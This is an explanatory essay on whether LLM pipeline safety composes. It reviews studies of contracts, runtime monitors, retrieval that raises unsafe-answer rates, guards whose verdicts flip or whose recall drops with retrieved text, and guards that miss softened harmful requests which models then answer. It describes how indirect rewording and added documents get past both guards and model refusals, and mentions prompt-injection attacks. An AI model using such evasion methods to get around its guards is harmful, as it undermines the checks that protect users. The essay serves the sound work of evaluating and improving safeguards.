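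Suppose two people are equally qualified for a job, so they must be treated the same under the job metric. A job advertiser bids to show its ad to each of them with 50% probability. A grocery advertiser bids with 80% probability for the first person and 20% for the second, which is fair under its own metric because the first is more interested in grocery delivery. There is one advertising slot, the bids are independent, and the grocery ad wins whenever both advertisers bid. The first person therefore sees the job ad 10% of the time and the second 40% of the time, although each advertiser is fair by its own metric.

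The proof shows that for any two tasks with nontrivial metrics and any tie-breaking rule, there are fair classifiers that combine into an unfair system.

The differences add up here much as privacy losses do. The gap of 30 percentage points is within the sum of the two metrics' limits, which are 0 points for the job and at least 60 for groceries. But fairness requires the combined system to stay within the job metric's original limit of 0, whereas differential privacy allows the total loss to grow and lets the data holder budget for it. Whether a property composes can therefore depend on how much deterioration its definition allows.

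Dwork and Ilvento also give a fix that changes neither classifier. The system chooses a task at random, with the same probabilities for everyone, then runs only that task's classifier. If a fair coin decides the task, both people see the job ad 25% of the time, but the slot stays empty more often. They show that components that seem unfair can sometimes be combined into a fair system, so testing only the parts can make a system look either more or less fair than it is.

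### Contracts between components

Stating what each component needs from the others can also make it possible to prove that safety composes. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses assume-guarantee contracts, an established method in systems engineering. A contract consists of an assumption about a component's surroundings and a guarantee that the component must meet whenever the assumption holds. If the assumption fails, the component can do anything without breaking the contract.

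To connect two components in sequence, one has to prove that the first one's guarantee implies the second one's assumption. The argument for the pair is then

$$A_1 \Rightarrow G_1 \Rightarrow A_2 \Rightarrow G_2$$

For example, a retriever might guarantee that every document it returns comes from an approved collection, and the next component's contract might assume this. If the retriever's own assumption holds, the final guarantee holds too. An engineer who replaces the retriever only has to check that the new one meets the same contract.

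The swapping argument does not apply to contracts, because a contract carries more information than a place on a list. The contract for α₁ would guarantee that it sends only the number 1, and the contract for β₂ would assume that it never receives the number 2, so the two are compatible. The contract for β₁ would assume that it never receives the number 1, which conflicts with α₁'s guarantee, so checking the contracts correctly rules out that pair.

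*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) states that monitors can run side by side and enforce all their rules if they watch entirely separate kinds of event. If they share events, assume-guarantee reasoning becomes necessary, and verification work grows exponentially in the general case. Several guards reading the same request share events, so combining them requires this reasoning.

A contract for a language model would have to specify which requests and documents the model is built for and what its answers will never contain. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (2025) attaches contracts to typed data, with some conditions that must hold before a component runs and others that must hold afterwards. For a record with a date and an amount, a program can check that the date is valid and the amount is below a limit.

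The paper also covers components that meet their contracts only some of the time. If each of two components breaks its guarantee at most 1% of the time when its assumption holds, the chain fails at most 2% of the time, even if the failures are related. This bound doesn't need the independence premise, but it still needs the transfer premise, because each 1% has to hold for the inputs the pipeline actually delivers.

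Assumptions about free text are much harder to check. Suppose a model's contract assumes that no retrieved document contains instructions addressed to the model. People can word the same instruction in many ways, and a document about such instructions may quote one harmlessly. A classifier can screen each document, but it is another guard with its own miss rate, so the contract is only as reliable as the classifier.

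*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) handles judgements of this kind by appointing an expert, which can be a particular model with a particular prompt, whose verdict the parties agree in advance to accept as the truth. In the paper's example, a family's contract for a trip requires hotels that such an expert rates at least 7 out of 10. The system can then prove that a booked hotel has the required rating, but not that it suits the family.

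### Rules that hold whatever the model does

A fixed rule on a system's actions can avoid the problem because it assumes nothing about the model. In the scheme that Ciliberto and colleagues propose, an agent must attach a machine-checkable proof to every tool call, showing that the call respects a contract. A separate program checks the proof and blocks the call if the proof fails. Their travel contract, for example, limits spending to 2,000 euros, including fees, and an agent cannot exceed that limit even under an attacker's control. The deployer can also change the model without proving anything again.

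The guarantee also depends on the proof checker, the software that isolates the agent, and the descriptions of what the tools do. If a payment tool charged a fee that its description left out, spending could go over the limit even with a valid proof.

Xiao and colleagues use simpler rules that need no proof from the agent. One example rule allows refunds only after approval and only up to $42, so the monitor blocks a $50 refund before it happens. They tested the system with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 280 customer-service tasks in seven domains. Without the monitor, the agent completed 91% of the tasks that the procedures allowed, and 32% of the forbidden tasks were correctly blocked. With the monitor, the figures were 90% and 98%. Putting the procedures in the prompt raised blocking to 94% but reduced completion to 64%. On a weaker model, the prompt method blocked 45% of forbidden tasks, while the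 monitor still blocked 98%.

Fixed rules can apply to text as well. A support assistant that can only choose among 200 staff-reviewed answers cannot write new harmful instructions, whatever its retriever finds, as long as nothing later in the pipeline changes the answer. It could still choose the wrong answer for a customer's situation, and it could not help with questions the staff did not anticipate.

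Rules on tool calls don't restrict the text an agent writes. Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded prompt-injection attacks on 22 models and checked each proposed call against their rules. Rules written without knowledge of the attacks reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks their system missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some of these only diverted the agent from its task, and others achieved their aim in the text of its reply.

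## Models and guards scored without retrieved text

Fixed rules do not restrict most of what a pipeline writes, so a deployer has to rely on measured safety rates for free text. Testers usually measure these rates without retrieved documents. Adding a retriever gives the model inputs unlike those it was tested on, which directly tests whether the rates carry over to the pipeline.

An and colleagues, whose separate scores for models and documents appeared earlier, also tested the two together. They asked eleven models the same 5,592 harmful questions, once without documents and once with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest for each question. Llama Guard 2 judged all the answers. Nobody had tampered with the corpus. The instructions differed mainly in telling the model to use only its own knowledge in the first run and only the documents in the second. With documents, Llama-3-8B's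 share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and seven other models also became markedly less safe.

### A forecast from two component scores

A deployer who wanted to predict the 9.2% would have had two component scores to work with. The model alone gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions, and 5.3% of the document sets contained a harmful answer. A forecast that looks cautious would suppose that every harmful set produces an unsafe answer, and that with all the other sets the model behaves as it does alone:

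$$\text{forecast} = 0.053 + 0.947 \times 0.003 \approx 0.056$$

This gives a forecast of 5.6%, well below 9.2%. Both assumptions were wrong, in opposite directions. When the documents contained a harmful answer, Llama-3-8B's own answer was unsafe only 31.5% of the time, so the first assumption raised the forecast by 3.6 percentage points. When the judges had rated the documents safe, the model still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time, about 26 times its rate without documents, so the second assumption lowered the forecast by 7.2 points. Questions with safe documents produced 81.8% of the model's unsafe answers because they were much more common.

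Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored 0.3% without documents, so its forecast is the same 5.6%. Its actual rate of unsafe answers with documents was about 1.0%. Harmful documents led it to an unsafe answer only 6.8% of the time, and safe ones raised its rate only to 0.7%.

The table repeats the calculation for all eleven models. The last column weights the rates for safe and harmful documents by how often each kind of set occurred.

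| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Harmful documents | Forecast | All documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
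| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 8.7% | 12.8% |
| Mistral-V0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% | 13.5% | 22.0% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 24.7% | 37.1% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 41.8% | 38.8% |

The forecast is too low for seven models and too high for four. For Llama-3-70B it is off by only 1.4 points, which might have led a deployer who tried that model first to trust the method. But the error is that small only because two opposite errors, of 3.5 and 4.8 points, largely cancel.

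A different formula would not help much. The first three models in the table have the same score without documents, to one decimal place, and all received the same documents. Any formula that used only the model's score and the documents' score would give all three the same forecast, but their actual rates range from 1.0% to 9.2%. The models differ in how they respond to documents, which can only be measured by running them with documents.

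### What safe documents change

In one example, An and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B for a guide to evading the police in a car chase. The model refused without any documents, but wrote the guide when given five harmless paragraphs about car chases and related subjects. Most of the advice was not in the paragraphs. One point was, but the model presented trackers that the police use to follow a suspect as a means of getting away. An and colleagues found both patterns again in the sample of answers they examined, even though the models had been told to use only the documents. They suspect that refusals do not carry over because summarising sources is too unlike the tasks in safety training.

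One retrieved paragraph noticeably changed the models' behaviour, and more paragraphs tended to make it worse, so a deployer can't avoid the problem just by retrieving less. Safety instructions don't seem to remove it either. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports that refusal rates fell on all four of its benchmarks once agents could look things up, and that prompts asking for safe behaviour generally recovered only part of the loss.

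Much depends on whether the "safe" documents really were safe. The judges probably missed some harmful ones, but they seem unlikely to have missed enough to explain Llama-3-8B's whole 7.9%. If the missed sets affected the model as much as the ones the judges caught, about a quarter of the sets they passed would have to be harmful to account for that figure. The judges would then have caught fewer than one harmful set in five. A smaller error would explain only part of the increase.

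Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, controlled the documents more tightly. They put 346 harmful questions to five open models under four conditions: with no documents, with a document that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic that did not contain it, and with random harmless documents. An answer counted as unsafe if at least two of three judges flagged it. All five models gave unsafe answers most often when the document contained the answer. With documents that were only on the same topic, Qwen-2.5-7B was clearly less safe than with no documents, Phi-4 was slightly less safe, and the other three were as safe or safer. Random documents made every model safer, partly because the models more often replied that the documents lacked the information.

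These results are milder than the earlier ones, in which safe documents raised the rate for nine of eleven models. The questions may explain some of the difference. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had a language model write questions from Wikipedia articles, and without documents the five models gave the expected answer to only 6% to 26% of them. A model can't reveal an answer it doesn't know just because it is given a related document, but it can write a guide to evading the police from general knowledge. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two experiments also used different models and judges.

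The random-document condition is relevant to deployers with a narrow corpus. A support assistant that searches only product manuals will mostly retrieve irrelevant pages for a harmful question, so it is closer to that condition than to a search of Wikipedia. Its rate could be lower than the model's score without retrieval. An and colleagues and Indira Saravanan and Fraser both used English Wikipedia, so neither experiment gives a figure for such a system or for one that searches the open web.

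### How much the judge could have added

Llama Guard 2 received only the question and the answer, so the documents could not directly affect its classifications. These matched a second judge's on 85% of answers. The 15% disagreement rate is larger than Llama-3-8B's increase of 8.9 points, but errors that are equally common with and without documents would not produce an increase.

The judge may still make errors at different rates with and without documents. Nearly all of Llama-3-8B's answers without documents were refusals, which are easy to label. With documents, more of its answers were longer texts about sensitive subjects, which give a judge more chances to flag a safe answer wrongly. The score of 0.3% shows that Llama Guard 2 rarely flags a refusal, but it is little evidence of how often the judge flags a harmless summary. The forbidden categories also include legal and financial advice,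 and An and colleagues acknowledge that answering a legal question from a collection of statutes may not be a violation.

Such labels can vary from judge to judge. The three judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* flagged similar shares of the answers overall, between 14% and 20%, but on questions about fraud Llama Guard 3 flagged 14.8%, WildGuard 16.2% and ShieldGemma 0.2%. The differences between conditions were broadly the same whichever judge labelled the answers, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

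### Whether the ranking survives

The evidence is more favourable to the weaker claim that component scores put models in the right order, which may be all a deployer needs. An and colleagues rank their eleven models by safety with and without retrieved documents, and 46 of the 55 pairs keep the same order in both rankings. Five of the nine reversals are between models whose scores without documents were within 1.5 points of each other. The other four involve Gemma-7B, which moved from sixth place to second when documents were added.

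Gemma-7B rose largely because it often fails to find answers in the documents, including harmful ones, rather than because it judges harm better. On 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, it answered 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, often because it wrongly concluded that the documents contained nothing relevant. The other ten models answered between 63.6% and 77.8% correctly and refused at most 4.7%. Gemma-7B's leak rate is low, but the same weakness would lead it to refuse more than a fifth of a deployer's harmless questions, and a new version that read documents better might leak more.

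The five models in *RAG-Safety-Bench* all read well, answering 82% to 92% of ordinary questions correctly when given the right document. Among them, the better readers gave fewer correct answers to harmful questions (a correlation of −0.70, though with only five models), so better readers are not necessarily less safe. Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B ranked first and second for safety with and without documents, but Qwen-2.5-7B fell from third to last when given relevant documents.

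Scores from attacks on a model alone transfer even less well, and in this case they overstate how well those attacks work on the pipeline. An and colleagues took attack prompts that worked against Llama-3-8B without documents and tried them with documents, and most failed. Attacks developed with documents did better, so a red team that tests only the bare model would collect many attacks that don't work on the pipeline and miss some that do.

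### Guards that read the documents

In the pipeline described at the start, the input guard reads the question before the retriever runs, so the documents can't affect it. Other pipelines put the guard after the template, where it reads the question and the documents together. An output guard may receive the same long prompt along with the answer. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how retrieved documents affect five guards: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which were instructed to act as guards.

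They used 6,795 harmful queries and, again, five paragraphs from Wikipedia for each. Every guard judged each query twice, with and without the paragraphs. For output guards, the answer stayed the same and only the prompt beside it changed. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the two verdicts differ. If g(x) is the guard's verdict on a query x, and x_RAG is the same query with documents attached, then over N queries

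$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\left|\{x : g(x) \neq g(x_{\text{RAG}})\}\right|}{N}$$

Computing the flip rate requires no labels, but the rate alone doesn't show whether the guard got worse, because a flip can correct a mistake as well as introduce one.

For input guards the correct verdict is known, because every query in the set is harmful. Documents flipped 10.9% of verdicts on average, and 72% of the flips turned a right verdict into a wrong one. Each of those adds a miss and each of the others removes one, so

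$$\text{change in miss rate} = \text{flip rate} \times (\text{share of new misses} - \text{share of new catches})$$

Llama Guard 4 flipped on 24% of queries, and about 90% of its flips were new misses, so its miss rate rose by around 19 points. The average rise across the five guards was 7.3 points. Applying the formula to the average flip rate and the average share of new misses would give only 4.8 points, which is too low because the guard that flipped most often also had the largest share of new misses.

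One document was enough to cause most of the flips. As an output guard, gpt-oss-20b flipped on 12.4% of cases with one document and 15.5% with eight, and the other guards' flip rates changed by 1.5 points or less. But the miss rate can keep rising after the flip rate has levelled off. For Llama Guard 4 as an input guard, new misses made up 55.1% of flips with one document and 94.7% with ten. By the formula above, the rise in its miss rate was about a tenth of its flip rate with one document and nearly nine-tenths with ten. A test with only one document would have shown that the guard was unstable, but hardly any increase in misses.

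She and colleagues also tried 1,569 harmless queries, most of them worded to look suspicious. Input guards flipped their verdicts on about 14% of these, but only a third of the flips were for the worse, so wrongly blocked queries became less common overall. Harmless documents seem to push a guard towards the verdict "safe", much as a higher blocking threshold would. A deployer could lower the threshold on a guard that has one to compensate, but this would not restore the original verdicts, because some flips go the other way.

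For output guards, adding documents flipped 8.4% of verdicts on 54,179 answers from eight models. The answers had no labels, so the researchers labelled 150 flips by hand, 30 for each guard. They found that 64% were for the worse, ranging from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama Guard 4. Some of these were false alarms. In a slightly larger sample that included harmless queries, 46.5% of flips went from "safe" to "unsafe". The figures therefore don't show how much the guards' miss rates rose, or whether they rose for every guard.

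A guard's stability on inputs also does not predict its stability on outputs. The second most stable input guard, gpt-oss-20b, was the least stable output guard. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable input guard, but it was the most stable of the three Llama Guards on outputs.

### Short harmful passages in long inputs

Retrieved text also makes the harmful part a smaller share of what the guard reads. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) placed short harmful and harmless texts inside neutral Wikipedia passages and tested 15 guards, counting strict and loose settings of the same guard separately, at lengths from about 250 to 32,000 words. The lower end of this range is the relevant one, because five paragraphs of the kind used in the retrieval experiments come to at least 800 words. When the length rose from 250 to 1,000 words, Llama Guard 3's recall fell from 66.1% to 37.7% and Llama Guard 4's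 from 55.5% to 25.1%. The recall of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b fell only from 83.7% to 81.6%.

A deployer who relied on short tests would also have misjudged how the guards rank on long texts. WildGuard caught 86.4% of harmful texts at 250 words, the fourth-highest recall, but only 13.7% at 4,000 words, where it ranked thirteenth.

Input length alone explains only part of the decline. When Chen and colleagues filled the input with copies of the harmful text, average recall fell from 85.4% to 67.5% between the shortest and longest inputs. With neutral filler, it fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. They repeated the test on six guards with conversations, computer code and Chinese text as filler, and recall dropped by 33 to 41 points over the same range of lengths. This makes it less likely that the problem is specific to English Wikipedia text, at least for guards.

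Llama Guard 3 did badly in *LongGuard*, but it was the steadiest of the Llama Guards on inputs in the experiment by She and colleagues. This may be because She and colleagues' template put the query at the end under its own label, while the harmful passages in *LongGuard* could appear anywhere in the text. If so, even a score measured on long inputs may not carry over to a pipeline with a different template.

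### Attempts to make guards steadier

She et al. tried two general remedies. The first, longer reasoning, reduced gpt-oss-120b's flip rate by about 0.5 points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs, but the smaller gpt-oss model ran out of space before reaching a verdict in around 20% of cases. The second, telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents, reduced flips for three of the five input guards and all five output guards, but for four of the input guards a larger share of the remaining flips were for the worse.

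Splitting the input works better for some guards. Chen and colleagues cut long inputs into segments of 64 to 512 words, ran the guard on each, and treated the whole input as unsafe if the guard flagged any segment. When they tuned the segment length to the guard and the input, the average F1 of six guards on their test set rose from 64.9% to 82.0%. The method takes more computation, and guards that already handled long inputs well gained little. It could also miss harm that appears only when two segments are read together.

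A simpler option is to show the guard only the question and the answer, as many pipelines already do. Its inputs are then more like those in its benchmark, although answers written from documents may still differ from the benchmark's answers. The guard doesn't check the documents in this setup, so a deployer worried about harmful or tampered documents needs a separate check for them.

### Evidence from newer models

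The models and guards in the two main experiments date from 2023 to 2025, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication on 2026 frontier models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested only open models with at most 14 billion parameters, partly because sending their questions to commercial models would have broken the providers' terms of service.

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) provide the closest evidence on recent commercial models in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* They compared four OpenAI models alone and inside five agent harnesses for scientific work. A harness is the layer of instructions, tools and software around a model, so adding one changes much more than the documents the model receives. They sent each of 50 harmful chemistry requests three times and counted a request as a failure if any of the three answers was harmful.

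On plain requests, with no jailbreak attempt, GPT-5.2 failed 2% of the time without a harness. It failed 20%, 24% and 72% of the time in three of the five harnesses, and the other two made almost no difference. The largest increase from any harness was 46 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 18 for GPT-5.6-Luna. No harness increased the failure rate of GPT-6-Luna.

Newer models may therefore refuse more consistently when their surroundings change. The sample is so small that one request changes a rate by two percentage points, and only the two models that did best belong to the Luna line. Lee and colleagues can't say which part of a harness caused the increases. The newer models also held up better under two simple jailbreaks, where the largest increase was 52 points for GPT-5.2 and 6 points for GPT-6-Luna. Under an adaptive attack, however, all five harnesses raised GPT-6-Luna's rate of harmful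 answers from 2% to between 8% and 30%.

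## Whether guards catch the requests the model would answer

Even if a guard and a model behave in the pipeline as they did in their tests, multiplying their failure rates gives the right leak rate only if they fail independently. An input guard prevents a leak only when it blocks a harmful request that the model would have answered. The usual guard score, recall on a set of harmful requests, also counts requests that the model would have refused anyway.

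The chain rule works in either order. For a pipeline whose only guard reads the request, it gives

$$\text{leak rate} = P(\text{model answers}) \times (1 - \text{recall on answered requests})$$

where "answered" means that the model gives harmful help when nothing blocks the request. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted guard blocks and model refusals separately, and the guard's share of the total ranged from 0% to 99% depending on what it was given to read. But a count of blocks can't supply recall on answered requests, because a blocked request never reaches the model. Somebody has to run the model without the guard.

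Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, did this for 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. Each request had three versions that asked for the same thing but stated the aim indirectly, directly or bluntly. Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, received every version eight times. Karne counted a version as answered if at least one of the eight responses gave the harmful help. The model answered 340 of the indirect versions (52.6%), 71 of the direct ones (11.0%) and 12 of the blunt ones (1.9%).

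Karne then ran seven guards on the same requests. Four were text classifiers that read only the request: Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b. The other three read Gemma's activations as it processed the request. Two of these were trained probes, one linear and one using attention. The third, Latent Guard, compared the activations with those for known harmful and harmless prompts. Karne set each guard's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

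All seven guards flagged more requests as the wording became blunter, while Gemma answered fewer. At every level of bluntness, each guard caught a larger share of the requests Gemma refused than of those Gemma answered. For indirect requests, the first share ranged from 1.1 times the second for gpt-oss-safeguard to 6.4 times for Llama Guard 3.

### A worked example with one guard and one model

Llama Guard 3 flagged 77% of the direct requests, so it missed 23%, and Gemma answered 11.0%. Multiplying the two component scores gives

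$$0.23 \times 0.110 \approx 2.5\%$$

But the guard caught only 35% of the 71 requests that Gemma answered. The actual leak rate is therefore

$$0.110 \times (1 - 0.35) \approx 7.1\%$$

Multiplication predicts 16 leaks, but there were 46. The guard's 77% score is a weighted average of 35% on requests Gemma answered and 83% on requests it refused. Because Gemma refused 89% of the direct requests, the score mostly reflects requests for which the guard wasn't needed.

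The same calculation for all seven guards, on direct requests, gives the following results.

| Guard | All requests flagged | Recall, refused | Recall, answered | Leak rate by multiplication | Actual leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 94% | 97% | 68% | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 89% | 91% | 69% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| WildGuard | 88% | 89% | 73% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Linear probe | 79% | 84% | 35% | 2.3% | 7.1% |
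| Llama Guard 3 | 77% | 83% | 35% | 2.5% | 7.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 74% | 78% | 39% | 2.9% | 6.6% |
| Latent Guard | 72% | 78% | 28% | 3.1% | 7.9% |

A stronger guard leaks less, but multiplication doesn't necessarily predict its leak rate more accurately. WildGuard's actual leak rate is a little over twice the predicted rate, while the attention probe, which flagged the most requests, leaks about five times as much as predicted. The predicted ranking is more accurate. The three guards with the highest flag rates also have the three lowest leak rates. Their order is reversed, but only four leaked requests separate the best of the three from the worst.

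These leak rates count a leak when at least one of eight attempts produced a harmful response, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower. The forecasts use the same rule, so the last two columns are comparable.

The claim in the study's title partly reflects how often Gemma refuses direct requests. Gemma refused about 95% of the direct requests that Llama Guard 3 caught, but that figure would still have been 89% if the guard's misses were unrelated to Gemma's. The gap between the two recall columns is the evidence that the guard and Gemma tend to fail on the same requests.

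Multiplying the guard's miss rate by the model's answer rate underestimated how often requests got past the guard and were answered. The relative error was larger for blunt requests, where both components scored better. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of these and missed 6%, and Gemma answered 1.9%, so multiplication gives about 0.11%. The actual rate was 0.9%, about eight times as high. On indirect requests, Llama Guard 3 flagged so little that multiplication gives 45%, and the actual rate was about 50%.

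The result rests on only 12 answered requests, of which the guard missed six. Safer models answer fewer unsafe requests, which leaves fewer on which to score a guard. WildGuard caught 9 of the same 12, which is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 43% to 95%. Llama-3-8B gave only about 17 unsafe answers in An and colleagues' test without documents, so scoring guards on those answers would be nearly as hard.

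### Traffic that mixes wordings

Real traffic mixes all three wordings, which adds to the error. Suppose a third of harmful requests come in each wording. Llama Guard 3 flags 62% of them and Gemma answers 21.8%, so multiplying the 38% that the guard misses by 21.8% gives a predicted leak rate of 8.3%. The actual rate is 19.5%. Multiplying within each wording first and then averaging gives 15.8%, so about two-thirds of the error comes from mixing the wordings. This is like the earlier case of traffic with an easy half and a hard half, except that here the indirect requests are hard for both the guard and the model.

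Public benchmarks may contain few of these hard requests. Of Karne's 647 originals, 335 were blunt, 298 direct and only 14 indirect. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a comparison of 33 guards, deliberately left out borderline requests. In that comparison, Qwen3Guard in strict mode caught 94.9% of the harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones. In Karne's study, the same guard in the same mode missed 290 of the 344 requests that Gemma refused when blunt but answered when softened. The studies set the guard's threshold differently, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

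### Explicit wording as a shared cue

Karne's explanation is that guards and models both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm, so softer wording makes both worse at recognizing harmful requests. Part of the evidence is a "harm reading" taken from a model's activations. The average difference between the model's activations on known harmful and harmless prompts gives a direction, and the reading is a new prompt's position along it. Karne expressed the readings in standard deviations (SD) of those for ordinary harmless prompts.

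In Gemma, the reading averaged between 3.1 and 4.9 SD for refused requests, depending on the wording, and between 1.2 and 1.5 SD for answered ones. For the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly, the reading fell by an average of 3.8 SD from the blunt version to the softer one. The reading in Qwen3Guard, a separate model, also fell for these requests, by 2.1 SD.

Karne tested the explanation more directly with a steering experiment. Karne used half the requests to compute the average change in Qwen3Guard's activations from indirect to blunt wording, then added that change to the activations for indirect requests in the other half, without changing their text. Qwen3Guard's flagging rate on the indirect requests that Gemma answers rose from 26% to 100%, while a random change of the same size left it at 26%. A change computed from harmless prompts alone raised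 it to 96%, so the effect doesn't depend on harmful content in the examples.

This shows that apparent bluntness is enough to trigger the guard. It doesn't show that a lack of bluntness caused most of the original misses, and Karne describes the result as consistent with that explanation rather than proof of it. The experiment also tested only one guard.

### What retraining gained and cost

If wording is the problem, training on varied wording should help. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197, resetting the threshold each time to flag 1% of the WildChat prompts. The table's last column uses XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process.

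| Training data | Recall, answered indirect requests | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests, three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

Training on harmful requests in all three wordings nearly eliminated the misses, but the guard also began to flag harmless requests for being indirect. Adding harmless examples in the same three wordings removed most of those false alarms and left recall at 89%. Gemma answered 105 of the 197 test requests in their indirect form, so the leak rate for indirect requests would fall from about 41% to 6%. Recall on 24 benchmarks that the guard had not trained on rose from 44% to 55%.

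The retrained guard's remaining weakness is that it flagged 9.4% of harmless prompts with alarming words. This might be a serious problem in an assistant for programmers but a minor one in an assistant for booking hotels. Adding harmless training examples that contain such words, and penalizing changes to the guard's scores on harmless text, reduced the figure to 4.8% and left recall at 88%. The same method raised Llama Guard 3's recall from 5% to 90%, but it also raised the share of XSTest prompts flagged from 1.6% to 13.3%.

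Karne tried a common remedy for false alarms, adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training set with original wordings. This reduced the guard's recall on indirect requests that the model answered to 4%. The added prompts tend to be indirect, so the guard apparently learned that indirect wording means a request is safe. This further supports the idea that wording drives the guard's verdict.

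Lowering a guard's threshold is simpler than retraining it, and for some guards it works fairly well. When WildGuard flagged 10% of harmless prompts instead of 1%, its misses among the 344 requests fell from 177 to 39. But few deployers could accept refusing 10% of harmless prompts, and even at that rate, Qwen3Guard without retraining caught only 68% of the answered indirect requests.

### Whether softer requests ask for less

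Softer wording seems to have left most requests asking for the same thing. If it had made them milder, the model would have been right to answer them and the guard right to let them through. Two people compared the three versions of 100 requests. One judged that all three versions asked for the same thing in 97 cases, and the other in all 100. Karne also had two automated graders judge the answers against the original request instead of the version that Gemma received. Both rated at least one answer harmful for 297 of the 344 requests, or 86%. Human annotators read a sample of 200 answers and found nearly all usable for the original purpose.

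The answered and refused requests at a single level of wording are different requests, so severity could still explain part of the gap between them. Gemma may answer the milder ones while the guards catch the more serious ones. The gap appears in all eight categories of harm when the four text guards are pooled, but severity can also vary within a category. If severity does contribute, the missed requests matter less than their number suggests, but multiplication still gives the wrong leak rate.

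A guard's recall on answered requests also depends on the model. Karne repeated the test of the text guards with Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests. The guards' verdicts were the same as before, but the ratio of recall on refused requests to recall on answered ones now ranged from 1.0 to 3.4. The ratio was 1.0 for gpt-oss-safeguard, so multiplication would have been nearly right for that guard on indirect requests. A supplier who sells only the guard therefore can't publish a single figure for its recall on answered requests.

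### What an output guard recovers

All seven guards check the request before the model answers. A guard that checks the answer could do better, because an answer may be explicit even when the request was not. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) compared checking prompts with checking answers, using Microsoft's Azure content filter and 1,250 handwritten prompts, about half of them harmful. GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 wrote the answers, of which 46 were harmful. People labelled both prompts and answers.

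The input filter flagged 581 of the 618 harmful prompts (94%) but stopped only 30 of the 46 harmful answers. Nine of the 46 came from harmless prompts, which an input filter has no reason to block. Of the 37 that came from harmful prompts, the filter stopped between 21 and 30, depending on how many of the other nine it also stopped. Its recall on these 37 was therefore between 57% and 81%. The filter missed 6.0% of the harmful prompts, and the models answered 6.0% of them harmfully. If these failures were independent, about two harmful prompts would have passed the filter and received harmful answers. The actual number was between 7 and 16. The gap that Karne found also appears with commercial models and a different guard, on prompts that nobody had reworded for the test.

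The output filter alone let 30 of the 46 harmful answers through, and the input filter alone let 16 through. Together they let 12 through, but they refused 24 more harmless requests than the input filter alone. Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, with GPT-5, another filter and automated grading. In that test, the output filter stopped 5 of the 16 harmful answers that the input filter let through, and refused 60 more harmless requests.

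These gains may be modest because most of the harmful answers were mild. People rated 39 of the 46 at the lower of the two severity levels that counted as harmful. By contrast, when Waibl and colleagues tested output guards on harmful answers from a model with its refusals removed, Qwen3Guard caught 95.8%. The comparison is loose because the guards differ as well as the answers, but a guard's high score on fully compliant answers may be a poor predictor of how well it catches the harmful answers that a well-trained model still gives. Karne tested no output guards, so it is still unknown how many of the answers to softened requests they would catch.

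Hu and colleagues also replayed two days of production traffic, about 150,000 inputs, through the Azure filter. Their rates imply that adding the input filter to the output filter blocked 52 more requests, 38 of them harmless, and reduced the number of harmful answers shown from about 120 to 118. On the handwritten prompts, adding the input filter had reduced that number from 30 to 12. So in ordinary traffic, the input filter would also have passed nearly all the requests whose harmful answers got past the output filter. An automated grader labeled this traffic, and privacy rules prevented anyone from checking the labels by hand.

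## Whether several guards fail on the same inputs

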